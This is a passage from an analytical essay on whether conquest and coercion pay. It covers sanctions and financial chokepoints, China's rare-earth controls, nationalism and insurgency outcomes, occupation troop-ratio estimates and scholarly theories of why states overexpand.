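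The state can also shut others out of a network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In early 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made an end to sanctions a condition of any nuclear agreement. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment, and its banks returned to SWIFT.

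It is hard to tell how much the disconnection contributed. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, while the United States pressed other buyers to cut back, and Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Iran agreed only to limit uranium enrichment, not to end it. After the United States left the deal in 2018, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks again, against the EU's wishes. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67 percent.

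A state that controls a hub also needs the right laws and institutions to use it against others. Farrell and Newman point out that much of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies and data centres, which made surveillance easy. But the American government had few legal ways to make those companies cut other countries off, and it believed that an open internet served American interests.

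In *Weaponized Plumbing* (2023), a review of Farrell and Newman's later book, Pelc objects that this power is hard to separate from more conventional kinds. Iran's case supports him. Foreign banks give up their Iranian customers because they would lose far more without access to dollars and the American market. This is Hirschman's unequal dependence. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Iran, Sudan and Cuba. South Korean banks held on to billions of dollars in Iranian oil revenue after 2018, a dispute that Engelsberg Ideas' *How America became the world’s Leviathan* uses to introduce American power over these networks. In 2023 the United States let $6 billion of this revenue move to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange.

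### How Russia adapted

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut several of its largest banks off from SWIFT. They left Gazprombank connected because European countries needed it to pay for Russian gas. Russia had also been building its own payment messaging system since 2014, when its seizure of Crimea led to the first calls to disconnect it from SWIFT.

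The Russian economy shrank by less than 2 percent in 2022, then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years, helped by heavy military spending. India and China bought much of the oil that Europe had stopped buying. Old tankers with obscure owners carried it, while traders in Turkey, the Gulf and Central Asia resold banned goods to Russia. These workarounds raised Russia's costs, and growth slowed to around 1 percent in 2025, but Russia was still fighting in Ukraine at the end of that year.

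Russia's pressure on Europe did not work either. Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports in 2021, and in 2022 it cut off most of its pipeline deliveries. Prices soared, but European governments found other suppliers and kept arming Ukraine. By 2024 Russia's share had fallen to about 19 percent.

### China's rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, after President Donald Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory. In June the United States agreed to lift some of its own export restrictions, including those on chip-design software, and China agreed to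 approve more licences.

That October China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, China paused the October controls for a year. The United States cut a tariff and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many Chinese-owned companies.

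The pause was due to end in November 2026. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November China extended it, but only to 10 January 2027. China also extended to 27 January a separate pause in its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The licences of April 2025 remain in force. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that China still prohibits exports to American military users. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond.

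Both governments are also preparing for the next dispute. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. American officials have urged other large economies to find new suppliers. China has been tightening its oversight of the whole supply chain, and China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) describes this with approval.

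New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep much of this power for some time. But using it gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. In the earlier example, if B learns to replace 30 units of trade instead of 10, it loses 20 in a break instead of 40, and A can demand only half as much. In 2010, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over islands. Japan then invested in other suppliers and, over the following years, cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

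### When does economic pressure work?

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues tried to measure this in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. The 2007 edition covers 204 attempts since the First World War:

| Aim | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Change of regime | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Weakening an army | 29 | 9 | 31% |
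| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |

These numbers may overstate how often sanctions work. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases and accepted only 5. He thought force had decided the outcome in many of the others. But the figures probably leave out many threats that succeeded before anyone imposed sanctions.

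Small demands seem to succeed more often than large ones, which fits Hirschman's argument. China could open ports and Argentina could cut tariffs without risking their governments' survival. A government that expects to lose power or territory by conceding will put up with much greater harm, as Russia has. Even when a state gives in, it has reason to find other partners, so the same threat may not work a second time.

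Finland under Soviet pressure is the best counterexample. In 1958 Moscow disliked a new Finnish coalition, so it halted trade talks and withdrew its ambassador, and the coalition resigned within months. Finland avoided offending Moscow for decades and stayed out of NATO. But it had lost two wars to the Soviet Union and shared a long border with it, so it had more to fear than lost trade. Finland kept its own elections and courts throughout, and it joined NATO in 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

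## Has nationalism made foreign rule more costly?

Moscow needed few resources to influence Finland because the Finns still policed and taxed themselves. A foreign power that wants to take over policing and taxation needs local people who will work for it, and many more who will tolerate it. Scholars often argue that nationalism, the belief that people who share a national identity should govern themselves, made such people harder to find in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

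In *Imagined Communities* (1983), the political scientist Benedict Anderson traced national identity partly to print. People who read the same newspapers in the same language came to see themselves as one community, even though most would never meet. The philosopher Ernest Gellner, in *Nations and Nationalism* (1983), gave more weight to the schools that industrial economies need, which teach everyone a common culture. Parties could then organise people around this identity, and cheap rifles and explosives let them fight for it.

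A shared identity also makes collaborators more expensive. The Tlaxcalans could fight for Cortés without betraying anyone, because they did not think of the Aztecs as their own people. A Frenchman who worked for the Germans in 1943 knew that his neighbours might call him a traitor, or shoot him. Suppose an empire pays 10,000 local officials 10 a year each, and together they collect 200,000 in taxes, so the empire gains 100,000. If each official wants another 15 for the danger and insults, the empire loses 50,000 and should leave by Gilpin's rule, even if nobody has attacked its troops.

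India fits this argument only partly. About 2.5 million Indians volunteered for the British-led army during the Second World War, while Britain held the main nationalist leaders in prison. But a naval mutiny in 1946 made British officials doubt that Indian forces would keep obeying them, and Britain left the next year. Only about 16 percent of Indians could read in 1941, so most couldn't have read printed material themselves.

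The sociologist Andreas Wimmer has tested the argument statistically. He and Brian Min compiled data on 484 wars from 1816 to 2001 and assigned them to fixed territories, so that Algeria has its own record even for the years when France ruled it. War was much more likely while an empire was absorbing a territory, and again while the territory was becoming a nation-state. Wimmer and Yuval Feinstein (2010) then studied when 145 of today's states became nation-states. This usually happened when a shift in power let nationalists overthrow or take over the old regime. Wimmer and Feinstein found no evidence that literacy or industrialisation made it more likely, which counts against Anderson's and Gellner's theories. But national averages can miss the small educated elites that led many independence movements.

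### Why do governments lose more often?

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined wars between sides of very unequal strength. The weaker side won 12 percent of them between 1800 and 1849, and 55 percent between 1950 and 1998. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found a similar change in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), which covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Governments won about 80 percent of these wars before the First World War and about 40 percent afterwards. Both datasets include governments that fought their own citizens, so neither measures the cost of foreign rule directly.

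Lyall and Wilson blame mechanised armies. Nineteenth-century soldiers walked through villages and often got their food there, so they learned who lived where. Soldiers in armoured vehicles get their fuel and rations from a distant base and meet fewer people, so they find it harder to tell rebels from bystanders. When they attack the wrong people, they may create new rebels. To test this more closely, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Airborne, which had fewer vehicles and patrolled more on foot, did better than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry. But the two divisions served in different parts of the country, and the 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's home region.

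Other research gives their explanation only limited support. If soldiers in vehicles struggle to identify rebels, wars fought by mechanised armies might kill more civilians. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no such link in data for 1989 to 2016, though he did not test who won. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes research that used the rotation of American and British units through Iraq to compare different kinds of force. It concludes that how commanders use their units matters, as well as how mechanised those units are.

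Andrew Mack, writing in 1975 after the American withdrawal from Vietnam, thought that when the stronger side loses, it is usually because it cares less. Suppose a great power values a colony at 10 and loses 1 a year fighting for it, while the rebels value independence at 200 and lose 15 a year. The great power should give up after ten years, but the rebels can last for thirteen, despite losing fifteen times as much each year. This explains individual defeats quite well, but it explains the trend only if something changed the stakes, since colonial subjects presumably always cared more about their country than voters in London did. Nationalism could have changed them by making independence worth more to the rebels.

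Voters in rich countries may also have become less willing to accept casualties. American support for the Iraq War fell about as far as it had for the Vietnam War, but after far fewer deaths. Edward Luttwak, who wrote about Rome's frontiers, attributes this change to smaller families. But Russia also has a low birth rate, and its government has kept fighting in Ukraine after losing well over 100,000 soldiers.

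Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is strategy. The stronger side won 76 percent of wars in which both sides used the same kind of approach, as when two armies met in open battle. When the approaches differed, as when guerrillas avoided a regular army, the weaker side won 63 percent. Weak actors could therefore have started winning because more of them turned to guerrilla warfare.

To explain why guerrilla warfare became so effective, *How the Transformation of Military Power Leads to Increasing Asymmetries in Warfare?* (Sieg 2014) compares Sudan in 1898 with Iraq after 2003. At Omdurman, 8,000 British and about 16,000 Egyptian soldiers defeated more than 50,000 Sudanese fighters. In Iraq, the United States had up to 160,000 troops and a few hundred thousand Iraqi allies against perhaps a few tens of thousands of insurgents. Sieg estimates that the ratio of the occupier's forces to its opponents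 was at least thirty times higher in Iraq than at Omdurman, yet gaining control took far longer.

Sudanese and Iraqi fighters were both brave, and many were driven by similar religious beliefs, so Sieg thinks the main difference was in what they could do. The Sudanese had poor rifles and no way to coordinate scattered groups, so they had to gather in one place, where British guns could kill them. Iraqis could set off a bomb by phone and drive away. Sieg uses nationalism mainly to explain why so many Europeans volunteered for the World Wars. His Sudan example makes the empire look stronger than it was, though, because the same movement had taken Khartoum in 1885 and governed the country for the next thirteen years.

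MacDonald, whose book on conquest stressed ties with local elites, argued in a 2013 article that the political setting had changed more than the wars themselves. Colonial governments had stronger support at home, fewer foreign critics and more local help, and they could choose which rebels to fight.

If Lyall and Wilson are right, an army should be able to win more often by patrolling on foot, while Mack would expect it to go home eventually anyway. France's war in Algeria supports Mack. The French had more than 400,000 soldiers there, many of them on foot, and tens of thousands of Algerian auxiliaries. They had beaten most of the guerrillas inside the country by 1960, but they left in 1962 because Algerians still demanded independence and French voters were tired of the war. But one war can't settle the argument, particularly since nationalism, modern rifles, radio and armoured vehicles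 all spread during the same decades.

### Which occupations succeed?

*Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004) looked only at foreign rule. Edelstein defined an occupation as temporary control by a state that intends to leave, and found 24 completed or long-running cases since 1815. He rated seven as successes, four as mixed and 13 as failures. A success had to protect the occupier's interests long after the occupation ended and achieve enough to justify its cost.

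Occupiers face a dilemma, because they need years to change a country but the population becomes less patient every year. Edelstein argues that people will tolerate foreign troops for long enough under three conditions:

- They need help, usually because war has destroyed their country.
- They and the occupier fear the same outside enemy.
- They believe the occupier's promise to leave.

Japan after 1945 met all three conditions, but South Korea did not. Most Koreans had just escaped Japanese rule, had suffered little destruction and wanted independence immediately. Occupations failed in 11 of the 13 cases where the population did not need help and succeeded in five of the seven where it did.

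Six of the seven successful occupations, including those of West Germany and Japan, began between 1943 and 1945, so they are closer to one event than to six separate tests. The growing fear of the Soviet Union may explain most of them. Edelstein judged both the conditions and the outcomes himself, knowing how each case had ended. His definition of success is also demanding. The United States had largely defeated the Filipino revolt by 1902, but he calls its occupation of the Philippines a failure because it was long and costly and made an enemy of Japan.

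Iraq is a better test because Edelstein published his forecast in the summer of 2004. He thought that Iraq met none of his conditions and that the occupation was heading for failure. The insurgency soon grew into a civil war. The last American combat troops left in 2011, and in 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities.

### Can a ruthless occupier make conquest pay?

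Edelstein left out Germany's occupation of France because Germany meant to stay. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) uses German-occupied Western Europe as its main example. It also covers the German occupation of Belgium and northern France in the First World War, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman concluded that a ruthless invader can repress resistance and make an industrial society work for it.

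Liberman measures the value of a conquest by comparing the share of output a conqueror extracts from captured territory with the share it mobilises at home. If it can use 50 percent of its own output for war and 25 percent of a captured country's, every 100 units of captured output are worth as much to it as 50 of its own. He considers this ratio of one-half a conservative estimate for a suitable conquest.

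The German figures for France are larger. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008) estimated that about half of French output went to Germany in 1943. Germany had only about 3,000 police in occupied France in 1942, because some 100,000 French police and gendarmes did most of the policing.

Liberman argues, against the usual view, that modern societies are easier for an occupier to control. Their people may be more nationalistic, but they also depend on wages, ration cards and food from elsewhere, and their governments keep records of where everyone lives. A farmer who grows his own food can ignore an occupier more easily than a factory worker can. This contradicts Sieg, who thinks roads and telephones mainly help rebels. Access to weapons may explain the difference, since most people in occupied France had no guns, while Iraqis could loot the depots of a large army.

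Some factories and farms hid part of their output from the Germans, and historians don't know how much. The occupation also lasted only four years, so Germany could use up stocks and run down machinery, which a permanent ruler could not do for long. Soviet control of Eastern Europe lasted four decades. Moscow took heavy reparations at first, but by the 1970s it was selling its allies cheap oil. *Vassals can be good for you*, a 1996 review in Times Higher Education, complains that Liberman qualifies his answer so heavily that it becomes almost abstract. The qualifications matter, since he thinks conquest can fail to pay if the territory is too poor, or if the occupier hesitates to use force or has too little time.

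Allied armies, not local resistance, did most to drive the Germans out of Western Europe. Repression worked for the Soviet Union in western Ukraine after 1944, even though nationalist partisans there had weapons, forests to hide in and considerable local support. Soviet forces killed many of the partisans, recruited informers and deported about 200,000 people, and by the early 1950s they had crushed the revolt.

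In a 2009 study of Chechnya, Lyall himself found evidence that even indiscriminate violence can reduce rebel attacks. He compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it had not. Attacks fell by 24 percent more in the shelled villages. The study covered only the months after each strike, but its result contradicts the common view that such violence always creates more rebels than it kills.

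Jacqueline Hazelton argues more broadly in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) that governments have usually beaten insurgents by attacking them, controlling civilians and buying off rival elites, with little reform for ordinary people. She includes Malaya, often treated as the model of a "hearts and minds" campaign, because Britain forced about half a million people into guarded villages there. But Britain had also promised Malaya independence, which it granted in 1957. That promise is close to Edelstein's third condition, and it means the victory does not show that Britain could have stayed.

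Russia is now trying to keep the parts of Ukraine it occupies. In the spring of 2022 its soldiers used gunfire and stun grenades against protesters in Kherson. Russia has since made pensions and medical care depend on holding a Russian passport, introduced its own school curriculum, and detained and tortured suspected opponents. A decree of March 2025 told Ukrainians without Russian papers to regularise their status or leave by September. David Lewis, a political scientist, argued in *The Quiet Transformation of Occupied Ukraine* (2024) that this mixture of violence and administration was strengthening Russia's hold on the territory.

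Partisans and Ukrainian agents have killed several Russian-appointed officials, but they have not forced Russia out of any large area. Ukraine's army did that in Kherson in November 2022. This seems to support Liberman, though Russia has some advantages that a distant empire would lack. It borders the territory, and millions of people who might have resisted have fled. Russia also had about 700,000 soldiers in the war in 2025, while perhaps 3 to 6 million people lived under its occupation. That is more than 100 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, about the ratio Britain reached in South Africa, although most of the Russian soldiers were facing the Ukrainian army.

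### How many soldiers does an occupation need?

The best-known estimate of the forces required is 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. It comes largely from Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). Quinlivan thought numbers should depend on the population because security forces have to protect and control civilians as well as chase rebels. He found about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952 and in Northern Ireland, but much lower ratios elsewhere. He called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that having enough troops would not guarantee success.

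Others turned Quinlivan's observation into a rule. A U.S. Army and Marine Corps field manual says that 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents is often considered the minimum, though it adds that any fixed ratio depends on the situation. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) objects that Quinlivan had only 13 cases. McGrath, in *Troop Density*, also finds questionable assumptions behind the figure, and his own study of seven operations suggests about 13 per 1,000.

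The Dupuy Institute prefers to count government forces per insurgent. In its 83 cases since the Second World War, governments with more than ten soldiers or police for each insurgent nearly always won, although some won with fewer. Quinlivan quotes a veteran of Malaya who called such ratios nonsense. They are also hard to use in planning, because nobody knows how many insurgents there will be until the occupation has begun. A popular revolt attracts more fighters, so the ratio partly measures how well the war is already going.

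Strategy also affects how many troops are needed. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that campaigns abroad have needed fewer troops per inhabitant when they tried to win people over than when they relied on coercion. This makes repression seem less efficient than it was for Germany in France. Analysts working for the US military estimated that a force of 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants has a 50 percent chance of success, and that a force of 40 per 1,000 has only a 75 percent chance.

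At 20 per 1,000, Iraq's 25 million people would have required 500,000 soldiers and police in 2003. The US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that an occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, but the Bush administration rejected his estimate. About 150,000 foreign troops were in Iraq in mid-2004, or 6 per 1,000. The total reached 20 per 1,000 during the American surge of 2007–08 only if we count every Iraqi policeman and all the support troops. Violence then fell sharply, but the extra troops were not the only cause, because many Sunni tribes had also changed sides by then.

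At the peak in 2011, Afghanistan had about 130,000 foreign troops and 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police, or about 15 per 1,000 inhabitants. Ten years later the Afghan government still listed roughly 300,000, but its army collapsed within weeks as the Americans left. Some of the listed soldiers did not exist, and many others would not fight for that government without foreign support.

The next table applies several ratios to the world's 8.2 billion people. The figure for India includes soldiers only, and the others are Quinlivan's.

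| Case | Security forces per 1,000 people | Needed for the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| British India, 1891 | 0.8 | 7 million |
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 47 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 54 million |
| Malaya, 1952, and Northern Ireland | 20 | 164 million |

The world has about 20 million active soldiers, or about 27 million including paramilitary forces. At Malaya's ratio of forces to inhabitants, a world ruler would need six times that 27 million. But most of the forces in Malaya were local police. At most 40,000 of the 111,000 came from outside, or 7 per 1,000 inhabitants. That ratio would require 60 million for the whole world.

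Those 60 million would also need relief. If a fraction f of an army is deployed at any time and each tour lasts T months, a soldier has

T(1 − f) / f

months at home between tours. With six-month tours and a fifth of the army deployed, that is 24 months. A ruler who wanted to give its soldiers that much time at home would need an army of 300 million to keep 60 million abroad. Longer tours would not change this total if soldiers still spent four-fifths of their time at home, though machines that did police work might.

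British India's ratio is much easier to reach. China has the largest army, with about 2 million active soldiers. If China could send all of them abroad and recruit two local soldiers for each, as Britain did in India after 1857, it would have 6 million, or about 0.7 per 1,000 people. But it would first have to defeat the other countries' armies and find willing recruits in nearly every country, and it would have almost no troops to spare if several rebelled at once.

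## Why do states expand beyond the point where it pays?

Gilpin's rule, that a state expands until further expansion costs as much as it yields, works best when the people who decide to expand also pay for it, but often they don't. For example, a shipyard owner keeps the profit from a naval contract that millions of taxpayers fund.

The English economist J. A. Hobson argued in *Imperialism: A Study* (1902) that Britain's recent conquests had been bad business for the nation but had benefited certain classes. Arms makers, shipping firms and exporters won contracts and customers. Well-off families found posts abroad for their sons, including those who had disgraced themselves at home.

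Hobson thought investors gained the most from expansion. By his figures, Britain earned about £18 million in commissions on all its foreign trade in 1899, while investments abroad brought in £90 to £100 million. He concluded that investors had far more reason than traders to want the support of the army and navy.

This comparison exaggerates how much investors gained from the empire. Hobson's own figures for 1893 show £525 million in loans to foreign borrowers and £225 million in loans to colonial ones. Investors could also have earned a return in Britain. If £2 billion earned 5 percent abroad and could have earned 3 percent at home, the gain from investing abroad was £40 million a year, and only part of that depended on British rule. But Davis and Huttenback later found that the upper classes received more from the empire than they paid for it, which supports Hobson's broader claim.

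Hobson also claimed that a few financiers, whom he described in antisemitic terms, had the final say over imperial policy. He doubted that any European state could fight a great war if the Rothschild bank opposed it. In 1914 Lord Rothschild tried to keep Britain out of the First World War and failed.

Hobson's point about unequal incentives has lasted better. *On Hobson on the Ideologies of the New Imperialism*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, reads it as an argument about the logic of collective action. People who each lose a little have hardly any reason to organise, even if together they lose more than others gain. A battleship that cost £1 million around 1900 cost each of Britain's 41 million people about sixpence. Few people would campaign to save sixpence, but the shipbuilder would campaign hard for the contract.

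Hobson admitted that the trades that profited were a very small part of British industry. To explain how they got their way, he relied mostly on the power of financiers and their influence over newspapers.

### How small groups combine

The American political scientist Jack Snyder offered a better explanation in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Groups with a narrow interest in conquest, armaments or economic self-sufficiency trade support so that each gets what it wants.

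Suppose three groups each want a project that brings the group 10 and costs the state 15. None can get its project approved alone, so they agree to back all three. Each group pays a tenth of the total cost of 45, or 4.5, and so gains 5.5 overall. Everyone else pays the remaining 31.5 and gets nothing, so society as a whole loses 15.

More groups may want to join, each with a similar project:

| Groups in the deal | Net gain for each group | Everyone else | Society |
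|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | −13.5 | −5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | −31.5 | −15 |
| 6 | 1 | −36 | −30 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −31.5 | −35 |

With seven groups, even the members lose 0.5 each. But a group that left on its own would give up its project and still pay 9 towards the other six, so it does better to stay. A coalition can therefore expand further than any of its members would like.

The people outside the deal still have to put up with it. They would object to losing 31.5 for nothing, but they might agree if they believed that a rival would otherwise take something worth 40 to them. Snyder argues that coalitions justify expansion in this way, by claiming that the state can only be safe if it expands. He found this belief behind every case of overexpansion by the industrial great powers, usually in some mixture of three forms:

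- Gains and losses add up. Each conquest provides resources for the next, and the loss of one outpost will bring down the rest like dominoes.
- Attack is the best defence. It is cheaper to fight at a distant frontier now than closer to home later.
- Threats make other states give way. The enemy is dangerous but will back down, and neutral countries will join the stronger side.

The domino argument brought Britain close to war in 1898, when a small French expedition reached Fashoda on the Upper Nile. British leaders feared that France would dam the river and ruin Egypt's economy. The Egyptians would then revolt, and Britain would lose the Suez Canal and with it the navy's route to India. India would mutiny, and Britain's economy would collapse. Even if each of these seven steps had a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the final collapse would be under 1 percent.

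Leaders who exaggerate a danger to justify expansion can find it hard to back down later. Some come to believe their own propaganda, and so do voters and younger officers. A minister who admits that the danger was exaggerated may lose his job to someone who still insists that it is serious.

### Germany before 1914

Germany's large landowners wanted tariffs on Russian grain. Heavy industry and the navy wanted battleships, and the army wanted to be ready for a quick attack on France. The landowners had little use for a fleet, but most of their representatives voted for it, and in 1902 the government raised grain tariffs.

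Each of these policies antagonised a different country. The tariffs hurt Russia, the fleet alarmed Britain, and the army planned to reach France through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had promised to protect. None of the groups needed Germany to have all three enemies at once, but their combined demands helped to produce that result.

German naval planners believed that Britain was hostile enough to cut off German trade, yet would not seriously try to stop Germany from catching up at sea. Instead, Britain built more ships and settled its disputes with France and Russia. Many German leaders took this as proof that their enemies were encircling them, and asked for more arms.

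In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, encouraged nationalist campaigners to demand a share of Morocco and sent a gunboat there. When he settled for a piece of the French Congo, the same campaigners attacked the government as weak. Snyder would call this entrapment. However, the historian Geoff Eley has argued that the nationalist leagues drew on real middle-class enthusiasm and often pushed ahead of the government. If so, the public's support for expansion did not come only from what the coalition told it.

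### Japan in the 1930s

Japan's army wanted land in China and prepared to fight the Soviet Union, while its navy wanted oil from South-East Asia and prepared to fight the United States. The two services competed for the same steel and money. In August 1936 the government settled the argument by adopting both aims, which committed Japan to preparing for war with two much larger powers.

Colonel Ishiwara Kanji helped plan the Japanese army's unauthorised seizure of Manchuria in 1931. He thought war with the United States was inevitable, but expected the Americans to stand by while Japan conquered the resources it needed to fight them. By 1936 he wanted a pause to build up industry. When he told officers in Manchuria to stop interfering in Inner Mongolia, they replied that they were only following his example. He also failed to stop the army from widening the war with China in 1937.

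Conquest did not make Japan self-sufficient. The war in China used up fuel and steel, and Japan still bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japan occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States, Britain and the Dutch stopped selling it oil. Several navy leaders doubted that Japan could win a long war, but the navy had for years justified its budgets by the need to prepare for war. In October the navy minister left the decision to the prime minister instead of saying openly that Japan should not fight.

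### Which governments should overexpand least?

Snyder attributes much of the difference between countries to when they industrialised. Britain industrialised early and gradually, and its businesses could move into other trades fairly easily. Germany and Japan industrialised later and faster, and had large, concentrated firms alongside powerful landowners or military officers. Several groups could therefore get what they wanted without anyone being able to make them consider the total cost.

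In a democracy, the people who would lose 31.5 can vote, and opposition parties and newspapers can challenge the government's claims. A unified ruling party also has reason to be careful because it depends on the whole country, so it should compare the total gain of 30 with the total cost of 45 and reject expansion. Hobson argued similarly in 1902 that either a socialist state with good accounts or a democracy that gave every interest its due weight would abandon imperialism.

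The Soviet Union under collective leadership gives some support to the idea that unified leadership restrains expansion. Snyder notes that it retreated when the United States resisted more than expected, whereas Germany and Japan pressed on. But it also invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and stayed for nine years. Unity is even less reassuring under a single dictator, because nobody may be able to stop him, and Hitler overexpanded without needing to bargain with a coalition.

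Democracies have a mixed record of restraining expansion too. British voters removed Disraeli in 1880 after costly wars in Afghanistan and South Africa, but they re-elected a government in the middle of the South African War in 1900. Snyder (2003), in *Imperial Temptations*, warned that the United States might defeat its own purposes through preventive war. The country spent more on its military than the next 14 countries combined, yet fear of terrorism made Americans readier to use force. Democracy also restrains expansion less when governments can borrow the money. Congress cut taxes two months after the invasion of Iraq, so voters did not immediately have to pay for the war.

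### Fear of weakness and fear of loss

Leaders may overexpand even if no group at home profits. In *The Vulnerability of Empire*, Kupchan (1994) argues that leaders who believe their state lacks the resources to cope with its enemies have good reason to adopt extreme policies at first. To win support, they promote an image of empire that changes what the public, officials and the armed forces want, so they can't change course when they later need to.

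Kupchan's theory ends in much the same trap as Snyder's, and four of the five countries he studies are also Snyder's cases. The two disagree mainly about how the trap begins. Snyder argues that groups invent or exaggerate a danger to get something they want, while Kupchan argues that leaders see a danger first and then look for support.

In *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, Taliaferro (2004) argues that great powers intervene in distant regions because their leaders can't bear to lose power, status or prestige. He draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and often take risks to avoid a loss.

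Suppose a leader can withdraw from a war and lose 10 for certain. If he fights on, he has a one in five chance of losing nothing and a four in five chance of losing 15. His expected loss from fighting is 12, so he should withdraw. But if a loss of 15 feels less than 1.25 times as bad as a loss of 10, he will fight on. This could explain why leaders persist in failing wars, and even risk war with another great power to continue them.

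Taliaferro applies the theory to Germany's Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, the United States in Korea, and Japan from 1937 to 1941. Japan fits the theory well, since in October 1941 the army minister, Tojo Hideki, refused to withdraw from China because that would throw away what so many soldiers had died for. Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed transcripts of the Japanese leaders' discussions that year and found results consistent with prospect theory.

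Loss aversion has a harder time explaining the Korean War. By October 1950 American-led forces had recovered South Korea, so going on to conquer the North looks more like an attempt to make a gain than to avoid a loss. It fits the theory only if American leaders had already begun to treat a united Korea as their reference point, the outcome against which they judged gains and losses. Loss aversion can explain almost any decision if historians infer the reference point from the decision itself.

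### Pressure from outside

In a 1992 review of Snyder's book, the political scientist Fareed Zakaria objected that Snyder turned to domestic causes too quickly. States have no world government to protect them, so a growing power has reason to seek more influence while it can. Germany had strong neighbours on two sides, and Japan depended on imports that other countries could cut off, so their leaders could see they were in danger without being persuaded by a domestic lobby.

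Outside pressure explains why these countries wanted more power, but it explains less well why they made so many enemies at once. Britain also faced several rivals around 1900, and it responded by settling its disputes with the United States, France and Russia. That comparison supports Snyder, though Britain already had a large empire and could more easily give up some of its claims.

Zakaria later studied the United States in *From Wealth to Power* (1998). According to a review by FEE, an American free-market foundation, he wanted to explain why the country showed little interest in expansion for a quarter-century after the Civil War, despite its growing wealth. Lynn-Jones, in *Realism and America's Rise*, was persuaded that American leaders sought a larger role when they saw their country's power grow. He was less convinced by Zakaria's criticism of defensive realism. Defensive realists,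 including Snyder, think restraint usually makes states safer because aggression unites others against them.

### How could historians tell these causes apart?

All four explanations fit Japan in 1941. The army and navy had budgets to protect, the leaders felt vulnerable and hated to give up China, and the embargo was running down their oil. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes would be more useful for comparing them.

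If Snyder is right, a group's estimate of foreign danger should change when its budget or profits are at stake, even if the foreign country has done nothing new. Kupchan's theory holds only if leaders express their fears in private before they start persuading the public. Taliaferro's theory implies that the same leaders will take larger risks after a setback than after a success. If outside pressure matters most, countries in similar danger should behave alike whatever their politics.

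Comparing Japan in the 1920s and 1930s should help test Snyder's explanation. In the 1920s, party governments accepted limits on battleships and withdrew troops from Siberia. In the 1930s, the military pushed the parties aside and Japan expanded, as Snyder would expect. But the Depression had also cut Japan's exports, and Chinese nationalists were threatening its position in Manchuria, so domestic politics may not fully explain the change. *Domestic Politics and Prospect Theory in International Conflict* (Rothman 2011) compared domestic and psychological explanations of Japan's decision to attack Russia in 1904 and concluded that psychology had limited power to explain it.

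### When politics at home stops expansion

Narrow interests can also block expansion that would pay. Suppose annexing a territory would bring the country a net gain of 5 but cost its sugar growers 8 by exposing them to new competitors. The growers will organise against it, while other citizens will probably do nothing because each would gain very little.

The Senate stopped President Ulysses Grant from annexing the Dominican Republic in 1870. The vote was 28 to 28, well short of the two-thirds he needed. Some opponents distrusted the speculators who stood to profit, and many did not want to admit a largely black population. Zakaria explains American restraint in this period by the weakness of the federal government, which could not easily turn the country's wealth into power abroad. His theory therefore also depends on domestic politics, mainly as a limit on expansion.

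The same brake can leave a state unprepared for real threats. E-International Relations' *Unanswered Threats*, a review of political scientist Randall Schweller's book, describes how domestic pressures can lead states to do too little against a dangerous rival.

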